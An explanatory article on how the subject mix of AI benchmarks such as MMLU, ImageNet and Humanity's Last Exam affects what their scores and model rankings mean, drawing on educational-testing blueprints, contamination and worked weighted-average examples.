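# How the domain mix of an AI benchmark changes what its score means

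## What a benchmark score is an average of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for grading the answers, that researchers use to test and compare AI models. The public usually sees the result as one number, such as "85% on a science test". That number is an average over the questions, so it depends on how well the model does in each subject and how many of the questions come from each subject. A model that is better at chemistry than at other sciences can score several points higher on one science test than on another only because the first contains more chemistry.

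A benchmark item is one question or task, which the grader scores separately. A subdomain is a group of items on one subject or of one kind, such as organic chemistry questions or issues from one code repository. A benchmark's domain mix, or composition, is the share of its items in each subdomain.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, illustrates how item scores become a test score with an item that asks for the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 gets an error of 0, any other answer gets an error of 1, and the test score is the average error over all items. Most knowledge benchmarks also average item scores, but they give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used multiple-choice test, has about 16,000 questions in 57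 subjects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks, uses a model's average accuracy over all of those questions as its MMLU score.

In a plain mean, every question counts equally, so subjects generally don't. According to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, each MMLU subject has at least 100 test questions. A subject with 500 questions has five times the weight of a subject with 100, even if nobody decided it was five times as important.

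### From a score to a claim about ability

A score of 85% on a science test means that the model got 85% of those particular items right. A reader who concludes that the model is good at science is generalizing to questions that weren't on the test. The mix of questions the reader has in mind is the target distribution. For a school it might be the questions that fourteen-year-olds ask in class, and for a drug company it might be mostly organic chemistry and pharmacology.

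Statistics offers a standard way to justify the step from a test score to an underlying skill. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger "super-population" of questions. If $s_i$ is the score on question $i$ and $n$ is the number of questions, the observed mean, $\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$, estimates the mean over the super-population, which stands for the underlying skill. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. A score of 85% on 400 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81.5% to 88.5%.

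This interval covers only how much the score would vary with another set of questions from the same source. If the source contains too much physics, another set drawn from it will too. Increasing the test from 400 items to 40,000 lowers the standard error to below 0.2 points but doesn't reduce the excess of physics. The larger test measures the average for that source more precisely, but the reader may need the average for a different mix of domains.

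*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together justify inferring a model's expected performance on new items from its score. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions can suffice. For the second condition, a random sample from the relevant population is enough. Domain mix affects whether the second condition holds, and that condition seems to be the hardest of the three to check. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the assumption of independent draws can't be tested directly and serves more as a guideline for collecting data.

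Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that the usual practice of averaging over test prompts is appropriate when the prompts are a random sample from some real-world distribution of interest. They argue that this assumption generally fails for language-model benchmarks, and that the distribution of interest depends on how someone wants to use the model. If they are right, no mix can suit every reader. A subdomain is overrepresented when its share of the benchmark is larger than its share of the target distribution, so the same benchmark can overrepresent physics for a hospital and underrepresent it for an engineering firm.

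### Three uses of a score

How much the domain mix matters depends on what the score is used for. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing models, measuring performance and tracking progress among the common purposes of benchmarks. A benchmark can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

Estimating an ability demands the most of a benchmark, because the level of the score has to be right. Some of the best evidence comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test by imitating the original collection method. Models still did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected,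 not to models having adapted to the old test.

The order of the models, however, stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about ranking much better than claims about absolute error rates. Miller similarly remarks that a score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in comparison with other models' scores. A skewed mix doesn't change the order of two models if one is ahead in every subdomain, but if one leads in biology and the other in physics, their order depends on the mix. It is unclear how far the ImageNet result carries over to language models, since all of ImageNet is one kind of task, whereas a language benchmark may run from law to chemistry. Siska and colleagues found that accounting for correlations between test prompts can change model rankings on major benchmarks.

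To track progress, a benchmark needs to keep the same mix over time. Reported error rates on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers read the fall as progress in computer vision. Educational testers have long made such comparisons. TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science held every four years, follows the maxim "If you want to measure change, do not change the measure," quoted in *Developing the TIMSS Mathematics and Science Achievement Instruments* (Aldrich, Bookbinder and Khorramdel, 2024). Its developers may change the weight of a content area by no more than 5% from one round to the next.

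In 2009 the governing board of the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) made a larger change when it introduced a new plan for the science test. Among other things, the plan raised the share of the test devoted to conceptual understanding from 45% to 60%. According to *What Does the NAEP Science Assessment Measure?*, a page from the US federal education statistics agency (NCES), results from 2009 onwards belong to a new trend line and are not comparable with earlier ones.

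Keeping a benchmark's domain mix constant makes its scores comparable across years, but the measured gain won't be accurate for every reader's mix of subjects. If models improve fastest in subjects that the benchmark overrepresents relative to a reader's own use, its scores will rise faster than the performance that reader sees.

### Content validity and the test blueprint

People asked whether a test's items suit its purpose long before AI benchmarks existed. Educational testers call this content validity. *Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) quotes Lennon's 1956 definition of it as the extent to which a person's responses to the test items are a representative sample of their responses to a real or hypothetical "universe of situations". Lennon specified that this universe is the one that concerns the person interpreting the test, which is very close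 to what the target distribution means here.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond break content validity into four parts. The developers must define the domain, the items must represent all of its important aspects, each item must be relevant to it, and the process of building the test must be sound. To check the second and third parts, testers ask subject experts, preferably at least ten, to match each item to a content area or rate its relevance. Some theorists object to the term because they consider validity a property of an interpretation of scores, not of a test. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond treat this as mostly a dispute about names, but the objection matters in practice for domain mix, since a mix can be sound for one interpretation and poor for another.

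The main tool for getting the mix right is the test blueprint, a plan that lists the subdomains of a test and the proportion of items in each. Testers settle it before anyone writes a question. *Development of a written assessment for a national interprofessional cardiotocography education program* describes a small example, a test for a course on monitoring a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions. The developers began with learning objectives on which midwives and obstetricians had reached a national consensus. Based on ratings of those objectives, they gave 37% of the test to management, 33% to classification, 24% to fetal physiology, and 3% each to indication and equipment. Because the blueprint states these proportions, someone who thinks equipment deserves more than 3% can dispute the figure.

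TIMSS works the same way on a larger scale. A committee of subject experts and the participating countries first agree on the weight of each content area. Staff then calculate how many new items each topic needs, given its weight and the number of items kept from earlier rounds. The countries try out about one and a half times as many items as the final test requires, with at least 200 student responses per item in each country. The developers then choose among the items that pass this trial, considering topic coverage as well as how well each item performed.

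A blueprint states the chosen mix of subjects, but that doesn't make the mix correct. The TIMSS and NAEP eighth-grade science tests, for example, cover similar subjects in quite different shares. Centurino and Kelly's *TIMSS 2023 Science Framework* gives the TIMSS targets, and the Florida Department of Education gives those for NAEP.

| Eighth-grade content area | TIMSS 2023 (share of score points) | NAEP (share of response time) |
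|---|---|---|
| Biology or life science | 35% | 30% |
| Physics and chemistry | 45% | 30% |
| Earth science (in NAEP, Earth and space) | 20% | 40% |

Suppose a test-taker gets 90% of Earth science items right and 60% of all others. If the shares in the table were shares of items, the average would be 66% with the TIMSS mix and 72% with the NAEP mix. Both figures are correct, and a reader who knows the blueprint can tell why they differ.

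Many AI benchmarks were assembled differently. Wolfe describes how graduate and undergraduate students collected the MMLU questions from freely available sources online. The number of questions in each subject therefore probably depends partly on how many practice questions people had already posted about it. For GPQA, a harder test in biology, chemistry and physics, 61 experts who held or were working towards PhDs wrote new questions, and its builders then selected for difficulty. The best-known subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions on which both expert reviewers agreed with the answer and at most one of three outsiders got it right. This kind of filter can unintentionally change the mix of subjects, because a subject in which outsiders can look up the answers will lose more of its questions.

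Freiesleben sees a general tendency in language-model research to choose test data for availability over representativeness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, also treats the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Convenient material can still give a good mix, but nobody can judge the mix without a stated target. Some AI researchers now argue for the older practice of educational testing. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) describes how test developers in that field usually define the domain first and then select items from it systematically. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) starts from the premise that scores are meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the intended domain.

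### Contamination and composition

Contamination can also make a score misleading, even when the domain mix is perfect. Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items, their answers or close variants before or during the test. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, and benchmark questions can get into that text deliberately or by accident. The model may then answer correctly from memory, in which case the score no longer measures the skill.

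Contamination concerns what the model has seen, whereas composition concerns what the test items are about. Contamination breaks Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition that the test data be independent of the model, and a skewed mix breaks their condition on how the items are sampled. Contamination also varies by model, so a model whose training ended before the questions appeared may be clean even if its successor is not, whereas a benchmark's composition is the same for every model that takes it. Replacing the questions but keeping the old proportions would remove contamination without correcting a skewed mix. Reweighting the subjects would correct the mix, but the leaked answers would remain. TIMSS uses weights to protect its mix and has item reviewers sign confidentiality agreements to keep the questions secret.

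OpenAI's GPT-4 showed apparent contamination in a 2023 test. Eriksson and colleagues recount how Narayanan and Kapoor gave the model programming problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts coding competitions. GPT-4 regularly solved "easy" problems that had appeared on the site before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the easy problems from after that date. The subject and nominal difficulty were the same in both groups, so the model had probably memorised answers to the older problems.

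ImageNet's mix of classes is skewed toward dog breeds. Its curators first chose classes largely at random from a much bigger database, then later added 90 dog breeds to make the test harder by requiring models to notice fine detail. Each class has about the same number of test images, so these added breeds account for roughly 9% of the score. A model that improved only at telling them apart could gain up to nine percentage points while hardly becoming more useful to someone who wants to sort holiday photographs.

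## How topic shares turn into scores and rankings

The nine-point limit on what a model can gain from ImageNet's extra dog breeds comes from simple arithmetic, which applies to any benchmark that averages over its items. Let $w_k$ be the share of the items in subdomain $k$, and let $p_k$ be the model's accuracy there, meaning the fraction of those items that it gets right. The score is then

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k ,$$

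where the shares $w_k$ add up to 1. The formula makes no assumption about how models work. It is the ordinary item average with the items sorted into groups, and it holds for any grouping, whether by subject, by language or by the length of the question. The shares depend only on the benchmark. The accuracies depend on the model and on how hard the items are.

### Limits on what the mix can do

Because $S$ is a weighted average, it can't fall below the model's lowest subdomain accuracy or rise above its highest. Someone free to choose the shares could produce any score in that range. A model that gets 90% in maths, 70% in biology and 60% in law would score 90% on an all-maths test and 60% on an all-law test.

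Real benchmarks rarely differ that much, so the effect of a small change is usually more useful. Moving a share $\delta$ of the test from subdomain $i$ to subdomain $j$ changes the score by $\delta\,(p_j - p_i)$. For example, replacing law questions that make up 10% of a test with maths questions raises the score of the model above by 3 points. The size of the effect depends on how uneven the model's profile (its list of scores by subdomain) is, and a model with the same accuracy in every subdomain gets the same score whatever the mix.

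Getting every question in subdomain $k$ wrong lowers a model's score by at most $w_k$, the subdomain's share of the test. A model that gets every law question wrong can still score 95% on a test that is 5% law. A score of $S$ therefore implies an accuracy of at least $1 - (1-S)/w_k$ in subdomain $k$. A score of 90% implies at least 80% accuracy in a subdomain that makes up half of the test, but a model with that score could have zero accuracy in a subdomain that makes up a tenth or less.

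### When two models change places

For two models, A and B, that take the same test, the gap between their scores is

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_k w_k\,(p_{Ak} - p_{Bk}) .$$

If A is at least as accurate as B in every subdomain, no term is negative, and no choice of shares can put B ahead. Their order can therefore reverse only when each leads in at least one subdomain. In the following example, A is the model from above, and B is less accurate in maths but more accurate in the other two subjects.

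| | Maths | Biology | Law | Score at 60/20/20 | Score at equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 73.3 |
| Model B | 75 | 80 | 80 | 77 | 78.3 |
| A minus B | +15 | −10 | −20 | +3 | −5 |

On a test that is 60% maths, A leads by 3 points. With equal shares of maths, biology and law, B leads by 5, although neither model has changed. If $m$ is the share of maths and the rest is split equally between biology and law, A scores $90m + 65(1-m)$ and B scores $75m + 80(1-m)$. They tie at $m = 0.5$, where both score 77.5.

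The tie also depends on what fills the other half of the test. If everything except maths were biology, A would need only 40% maths to draw level, and if it were all law, A would need about 57%. So knowing that a test is half maths isn't enough to tell which model it favours.

The formula also shows how much the mix must change to erase a lead. The smallest change that would erase A's 3-point lead on the 60/20/20 test is to replace maths items, where A is furthest ahead, with law items, where it is furthest behind. Each percentage point of the test replaced this way reduces the lead by 0.35 points, so replacing about 9% of the test is enough. A 20-point lead would remain if less than half the test were replaced this way, so the mix matters most when models have similar scores.

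### Comparing scores across versions of a benchmark

Benchmark builders sometimes release a new version with different shares. If a newer model scores higher or lower on it than an older model did on the first version, part of the difference comes from the mix and part from the models' accuracy. With 1 and 2 marking the two versions, and bars marking the average of the two values, the change splits exactly:

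$$S_2 - S_1 = \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{2k} - w_{1k})\,\bar{p}_k}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \bar{w}_k\,(p_{2k} - p_{1k})}_{\text{performance}} .$$

Suppose model A scored 80 on the 60/20/20 version. Its successor takes a new version with equal shares and gets 94% in maths, 76% in biology and 67% in law, for an overall score of 79. The overall score has fallen by a point even though the model has improved in every subject. By the formula, the change in mix accounts for −6.3 points and the change in performance for +5.3.

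These two figures depend slightly on the order of the calculation. Changing the mix first and the accuracies second gives −6.7 and +5.7, while the opposite order gives −6 and +5. Using averages, as above, gives figures halfway between the two results.

The main practical obstacle is that many published results give only total accuracy, while the calculation needs accuracy by subdomain for both versions. The performance part can also mislead. If the new law questions are harder than the old ones, accuracy in law falls and the formula counts the fall as worse performance. The rebuilt ImageNet test had the same classes as the original, so the formula would attribute the whole drop in accuracy to performance, even though the models were the same.

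### Item average and subject average on MMLU

There are two common ways to combine subject scores into one number, and both are weighted averages. The item average, or micro-average, counts every item equally, so a subject's weight is its share of the items. The subject average, or macro-average, is the mean of the subject scores, so each of $K$ subjects has weight $1/K$.

The choice between averaging over questions and averaging over subjects could matter a good deal on MMLU because its subjects differ so much in size. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports 14,042 test questions, of which 1,534 (10.9%) are in professional law and 895 (6.4%) are in moral scenarios. Ten subjects, including abstract algebra, computer security and medical genetics, have only 100 questions each, so professional law has about one and a half times as many as all ten together. Averaging over subjects gives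 each of the 57 subjects a weight of 1.75%.

With these shares, a model could get every abstract algebra question wrong and still score 99.3% by item average. Even an excellent score reveals little about most individual subjects. A model with an item average of 95% must have got at least 54% of the professional law questions right. Besides law, only moral scenarios and "miscellaneous" make up more than 5% of the test. A model could score 95% and still get every question wrong in any one of the other 54 subjects. No real model is likely to have such a profile, but the score alone doesn't show that.

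Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, object to raw totals on MMLU for this reason. They also warn against fitting a single item response model (a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability from right and wrong answers) to all the questions at once, because the large subjects would dominate that estimate too. Their method estimates an ability for each subject and an overall ability together, so that results in one subject help refine the estimates for the others. They define the overall ability as the one closest, on average, to all the subject abilities. They leave out the "miscellaneous" questions, which they consider too varied to form a coherent subject.

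Giving each subject the same weight seems fairer, but it has an arbitrary element of its own. A field's weight then depends on how many subjects the builders divided it into. Adding up related MMLU subjects shows how much this matters:

| Field (number of MMLU subjects) | Items | Weight in item average | Weight in subject average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (3) | 1,763 | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| Psychology (2) | 1,157 | 8.2% | 3.5% |
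| Mathematics and statistics (5) | 1,064 | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Computing (4) | 412 | 2.9% | 7.0% |

Switching from the item average to the subject average more than halves the weight of law and more than doubles that of computing. Computing gains because MMLU has separate subjects for high-school computer science, college computer science, computer security and machine learning. If the builders had merged these four, computing's weight in the subject average would have been under 2%. Neither average is based on a stated view of how much law or computing a test of general knowledge should contain.

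Small subjects also make the subject average a little noisier, since 100 questions in abstract algebra get as much weight as 1,534 in law. For a model with 80% accuracy in every MMLU subject, the standard error is about 0.34 points for the item average and 0.41 for the subject average. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also weights subjects equally, but does so by drawing 100 questions at random from each. This method is simple, but it discards more than half of the test and would raise the standard error in this example to about 0.53 points.

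How far the two averages differ for a real model depends on whether the model does better in large subjects or in small ones. If $n_k$ is the number of items in subject $k$ and $\bar{n}$ is the mean number per subject, then

$$S_{\text{item}} - S_{\text{subject}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_k, p_k)}{\bar{n}} .$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive if accuracy tends to be higher in larger subjects and negative if it tends to be lower. When accuracy is unrelated to size, the two averages agree, even if the subjects differ greatly in size.

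Meta has published both averages for its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024. The subject averages below come from the model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, and the item averages come from *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*. Model names include the number of parameters in billions, and "instruct" marks the versions trained further as assistants.

| Llama 3.1 model | MMLU subject average | MMLU item average |
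|---|---|---|
| 8B | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| 70B | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| 405B | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| 8B instruct | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| 70B instruct | 83.6 | 84.0 |
| 405B instruct | 87.3 | 87.7 |

The two averages differ by at most 1.1 points, and the order of the models is the same in both columns. The difference varies between models. Before the further training, the 405B model scores 18.5 points higher than the 8B model by subject average and 19.8 points higher by item average. Someone who compared one company's subject average with another's item average could easily mistake the gap between the two averaging methods for a difference between models.

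That kind of mistake is easy to make even with careful documentation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the model card labels the instruct models' scores of 48.3, 66.4 and 73.3 as item averages. The evaluation notes give item averages of 47.0, 65.1 and 72.2 for the same models and state that Meta reports subject averages by default. The card's label is therefore probably wrong, and its scores are 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than the item averages in the notes.

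The pattern of small shifts and a stable order also appears in genetics. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA and other genetic sequences, ranks 40 models by two averages, one over all 100 tasks and one that gives its categories equal weight. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models whose scores were sensitive to the choice of average were those working outside the domain they were built for. The formula predicts this, because such models tend to score unevenly across categories.

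Even when the two averages agree, they may not show how a model ranks in a particular subject. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) shows two MMLU subjects for which ranking models by average accuracy is a poor guide. It proposes giving each model a range of ranks that reflects how its position varies between subjects.

### Early evidence from correlated items

Meta's comparison uses only two sets of weights. In 2024 Siska and colleagues tried many more, on four benchmarks and with models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They introduce the problem with an imaginary test of 12 prompts, seven of which are about maths. The model that is best at maths ranks first when all prompts count equally, but not under a different weighting.

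Siska and colleagues were mainly concerned that items are often correlated, meaning that models tend to pass or fail them together. Ten questions that all depend on the same skill give less information than ten unrelated ones, but they still count ten times in the average. To detect such correlations, the researchers recorded which models succeeded on which prompts. They then shuffled each model's results among the prompts, which keeps its overall score but removes any pattern across prompts. On all four benchmarks, the real results showed more similarity between prompts than the shuffled ones, though not on every measure they tried.

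Subject matter didn't always explain the pattern. One of the benchmarks, ANLI, tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a short text. Human annotators' explanations of why a model had failed, such as that it "might not know math", predicted the results, but similarity between the texts did not. Arithmetic can thus be a hidden subdomain of a reading test, and no published list of topics would include its share. The formula for $S$ also works for hidden groups, but a reader can't apply it to a group that nobody has identified.

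Siska and colleagues then changed the weights. They grouped prompts by how models performed on them, then either weighted each prompt by its distance from the centre of its group or kept only the central prompt of each group. In comparisons of 8 to 14 models, some models moved by as many as five places. The researchers also gave every prompt a random weight and repeated this 100,000 times. A model's score could change by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks. The top two models swapped places in about half of the trials on ANLI, but almost never on CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarising news articles.

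The result with random weights is weak evidence about topics, because random weights on individual prompts don't favour any subject consistently. They make a score vary about as much as drawing a new random test from the same source would. With 1,200 prompts, the size of ANLI's test set, and an accuracy of 70%, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, so the most extreme of 100,000 trials would lie five or six points from the original score by chance alone. The top two models swapped places in half of the trials mostly because they were nearly tied. The regrouping experiment is closer to a change of domain mix, but it keeps only the central prompts, which shrinks the test and so adds noise.

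### Resampling with realistic mixes

A later experiment used mixes that people might choose. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks in which a classifier has labelled each item by subject. The experiment covered 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Olmo. The researchers drew simulated tests of 1,000 items each from the collection, with 100 tests for each of four mixes. The first mix was a random draw from the pool, and the second was stratified by subject. The third copied the subject mix of MixEval, a benchmark meant to resemble real user queries, and the fourth copied that of the questions people ask on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers.

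A model's score varied between its best and worst mix by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. (The full table of English scores implies a slightly higher average, about 3.7.) These effects are moderate. The four mixes moved Qwen3-32B's score by about four points, but a sufficiently extreme mix could move it by almost 28, because the model got 53.0% of art and sports items right and 80.9% of science items.

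The order of the models changed little across mixes. In the English results, the same five models came last, in the same order, under every mix. The changes were mainly between third and eighth place, where only about two points separated six models in the random mix. No model moved more than three places. One reason is that much of the variation in scores was common to all models. Scores averaged over the 15 models were 60.8% in the random mix and 57.5% in the stratified one, which shows that the stratified tests were harder. A common shift makes scores from different mixes hard to compare but does not change the ranking.

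*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* puts more emphasis on the changes. The researchers tested whether each model's rank shifted between each pair of mixes, and found a statistically significant shift in 53.3% of the English comparisons. But with 100 simulated tests per mix, a shift can be statistically significant and still too small to matter to anyone choosing a model.

Models differed much more in their subject scores than in their overall scores. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) ranked in one order in science and the opposite order in art and sports. Qwen3-32B beat Mixtral-8x7B by 15.6 points in science but lost to it by 5.8 in art and sports. Among pairs with overall scores within five points of each other, the median overall gap was only 1.24 points, but the average absolute gap across subjects for these pairs had a median of 4.70 points and a maximum of 8.46.

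Arithmetic explains part of this contrast. Differences with opposite signs cancel in an average, so the average size of the subject gaps can't be smaller than the gap between the subject averages. Sampling error also widens the subject gaps. But the English evaluation used almost 33,000 items in six broad subjects, so chance probably explains only a small part of the 4.70 points, and models with nearly equal totals did have different strengths.

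The two best models in the experiment, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, show how a difference in profiles can decide first place:

| Subject | Qwen3-30B (%) | Qwen3-Next-80B (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 84.7 | 75.1 | +9.6 |
| Science | 82.9 | 81.6 | +1.3 |
| Humanities and social science | 69.8 | 72.3 | −2.5 |
| Social intelligence | 53.2 | 57.7 | −4.5 |
| Culture | 64.7 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
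| Art and sports | 61.0 | 66.2 | −5.2 |

With equal weights for the six subjects, the formula gives 69.4% for Qwen3-30B and 70.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models scored 69.3% and 70.4% in the stratified tests, so the subject scores predict the total almost exactly. Qwen3-30B leads by so much in technology that the two models would tie if technology's share rose from a sixth to a quarter of the test, with the other subjects sharing the rest equally. A larger share would put Qwen3-30B ahead. Of the four mixes, only the one from Chatbot Arena put Qwen3-30B first, by 74.4% to 72.7%. Humanities and social science, where Qwen3-Next-80B does better, make up only about a quarter of that mix, compared with more than half of the MixEval mix.

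The researchers also built tests for particular uses, including an English legal chatbot. The chatbot test gave equal weight to legal questions, questions that require reasoning, and questions with free-form answers. Qwen3-30B again moved into first place, with 70.7% to 69.8% for Qwen3-Next-80B. On the legal questions alone, the best of the 15 models was Llama 3 70B, which came fifth on the chatbot test. A law firm that cared mainly about legal knowledge would have had reason to choose Llama 3 70B over the model that ranked first on the chatbot test.

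## How a benchmark comes to have its mix of topics

In the resampling experiment, researchers picked the mixes on purpose. Most benchmarks get theirs as a by-product of how people build them. Builders gather candidate questions, discard some and publish the rest, and every step that treats subjects differently changes their shares. If $n_k$ candidate questions arrive in subdomain $k$ and a fraction $r_k$ of them survive, the subdomain's share of the finished test is

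$$w_k = \frac{n_k r_k}{\sum_j n_j r_j} .$$

Suppose contributors send in 1,000 maths questions and 1,000 history questions. A difficulty check keeps 30% of the maths questions and 10% of the history questions, and reviewers then approve 60% of the maths questions that are left and 40% of the history questions. The finished test has 180 maths questions and 40 history questions. It is 82% maths, although contributors sent in equal numbers of each and nobody set a target for either subject.

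### Where the items come from

Bean and colleagues counted how often benchmark builders use each method of finding items. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow 46,114 papers, published at six major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, to 522. A team of 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

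In 12.3% of the papers, the builders relied only on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easy to get. Another 27.0% used it for part of the benchmark, bringing the total to about 39%, though elsewhere the review gives the total as 27.0%. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 7.0% drew all of them that way.

About 43% of the benchmarks reuse items from earlier benchmarks, and 38% draw on human exams and other existing sources. Reuse carries the old mix of topics into the new benchmark. A benchmark that samples evenly from MMLU's questions, for example, will also be weighted heavily toward law. The mix in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, comes from the code repositories its builders used.

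Borrowed material can also be skewed within a subject. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths competition that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. A list of topics would not reveal this skew, because AIME still covers algebra and geometry.

### Prizes and volunteers

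Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI. The organisers recruited nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). They paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author, and contributors with more accepted questions came earlier in the author list.

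The version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the resulting mix:

| Subject group | Share of HLE questions |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Other | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |

The prizes were the same for every subject, although questions take more work to write in some subjects than in others. A mathematician can invent a problem, derive the answer and be fairly sure that both are new and correct, while a biologist may need an experiment or an obscure paper to back up the answer. Equal prizes and an author list ordered by the number of accepted questions therefore probably favour subjects in which one person can write many good questions quickly.

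The tilt toward maths is partly deliberate. Phan and colleagues write that HLE "emphasizes world-class mathematics problems" because these test reasoning skills that apply in many fields, and the Nature version acknowledges that maths and the sciences are more heavily represented. But this preference doesn't explain why maths makes up 41% rather than 25% or 60%. The exact share probably reflects what contributors submitted and how much of it passed screening. The totals for each stage aren't split by subject, so it is unclear how much each stage contributed.

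Contributors also chose the subject labels for their own questions. The labels range from quantum mechanics to chess and classical ballet, and some overlap. Someone with a question about formal logic could reasonably have filed it under logic, philosophy, mathematics or computer science, so the shares in the table are a little less precise than they look.

### Answers that are easy to grade

Automatic grading works best when each question has a short answer that a program can compare with the official one. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks use exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and 40.7% use only that method. In HLE, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice and the rest require an exact answer.

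The HLE organisers told reviewers to give the lowest score to requests such as "Give a proof of..." or "Explain why...", and to any question about what is ethical. They also ruled out questions that depend on personal interpretation. These rules probably exclude more of philosophy, law and literature than of physics. The organisers partly allowed for this by applying the "graduate level" requirement less strictly outside the sciences. They also suggested ways to make questions in these fields gradable, such as adding "as of 2024" to a question about law.

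Gradability also affects which parts of a subject get into the test. One sample HLE question in classics is to translate a Palmyrene inscription from a tombstone, and one in linguistics is to identify the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms. Both take scholarship, but neither calls for an interpretation of the text. The maths questions, which make up 41% of HLE, all have a definite final answer, so none requires a written proof, although proofs are central to research mathematics.

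Builders can avoid depending on volunteers by generating questions with software. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) describes ChemIQ, a test built this way, with 816 questions about organic molecules in eight categories. Its builders could set the exact number of questions in each category, but their choice of categories still depended on what a program can produce and check. When a model has to name a molecule, for example, software converts the name back into a structure and compares it with the original. Laboratory technique would be much harder to test this way.

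Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a "familiar recipe" for reasoning tests that it now considers obsolete. The recipe includes easy grading and text-only tasks that experts can finish in a few hours. Epoch AI suggests submitting AI work to existing venues where people judge each other's work, such as law reviews, short-story contests and machine-learning conferences. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad have already graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the students'. This kind of grading is slow and expensive, but it would let benchmarks cover some of the fields that short-answer questions exclude.

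### Discarding what current models can answer

HLE contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. Every model had to fail if the question needed an exact answer, but at most one could succeed if it was multiple-choice, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through to human reviewers. The reviewers and organisers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, from which they drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

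This filter gives extra weight to whatever the chosen models were bad at when the test was built, which can vary widely between models. One task in ChemIQ, for example, is to count the carbon atoms in a molecule written in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of text. Runcie and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 4% of these questions right, while o3-mini, released a few months after the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, got between 70% and 92%, depending on how long it reasoned. A filter that used only GPT-4o would have kept almost all of these questions, while one that used only o3-mini would have rejected most of them.

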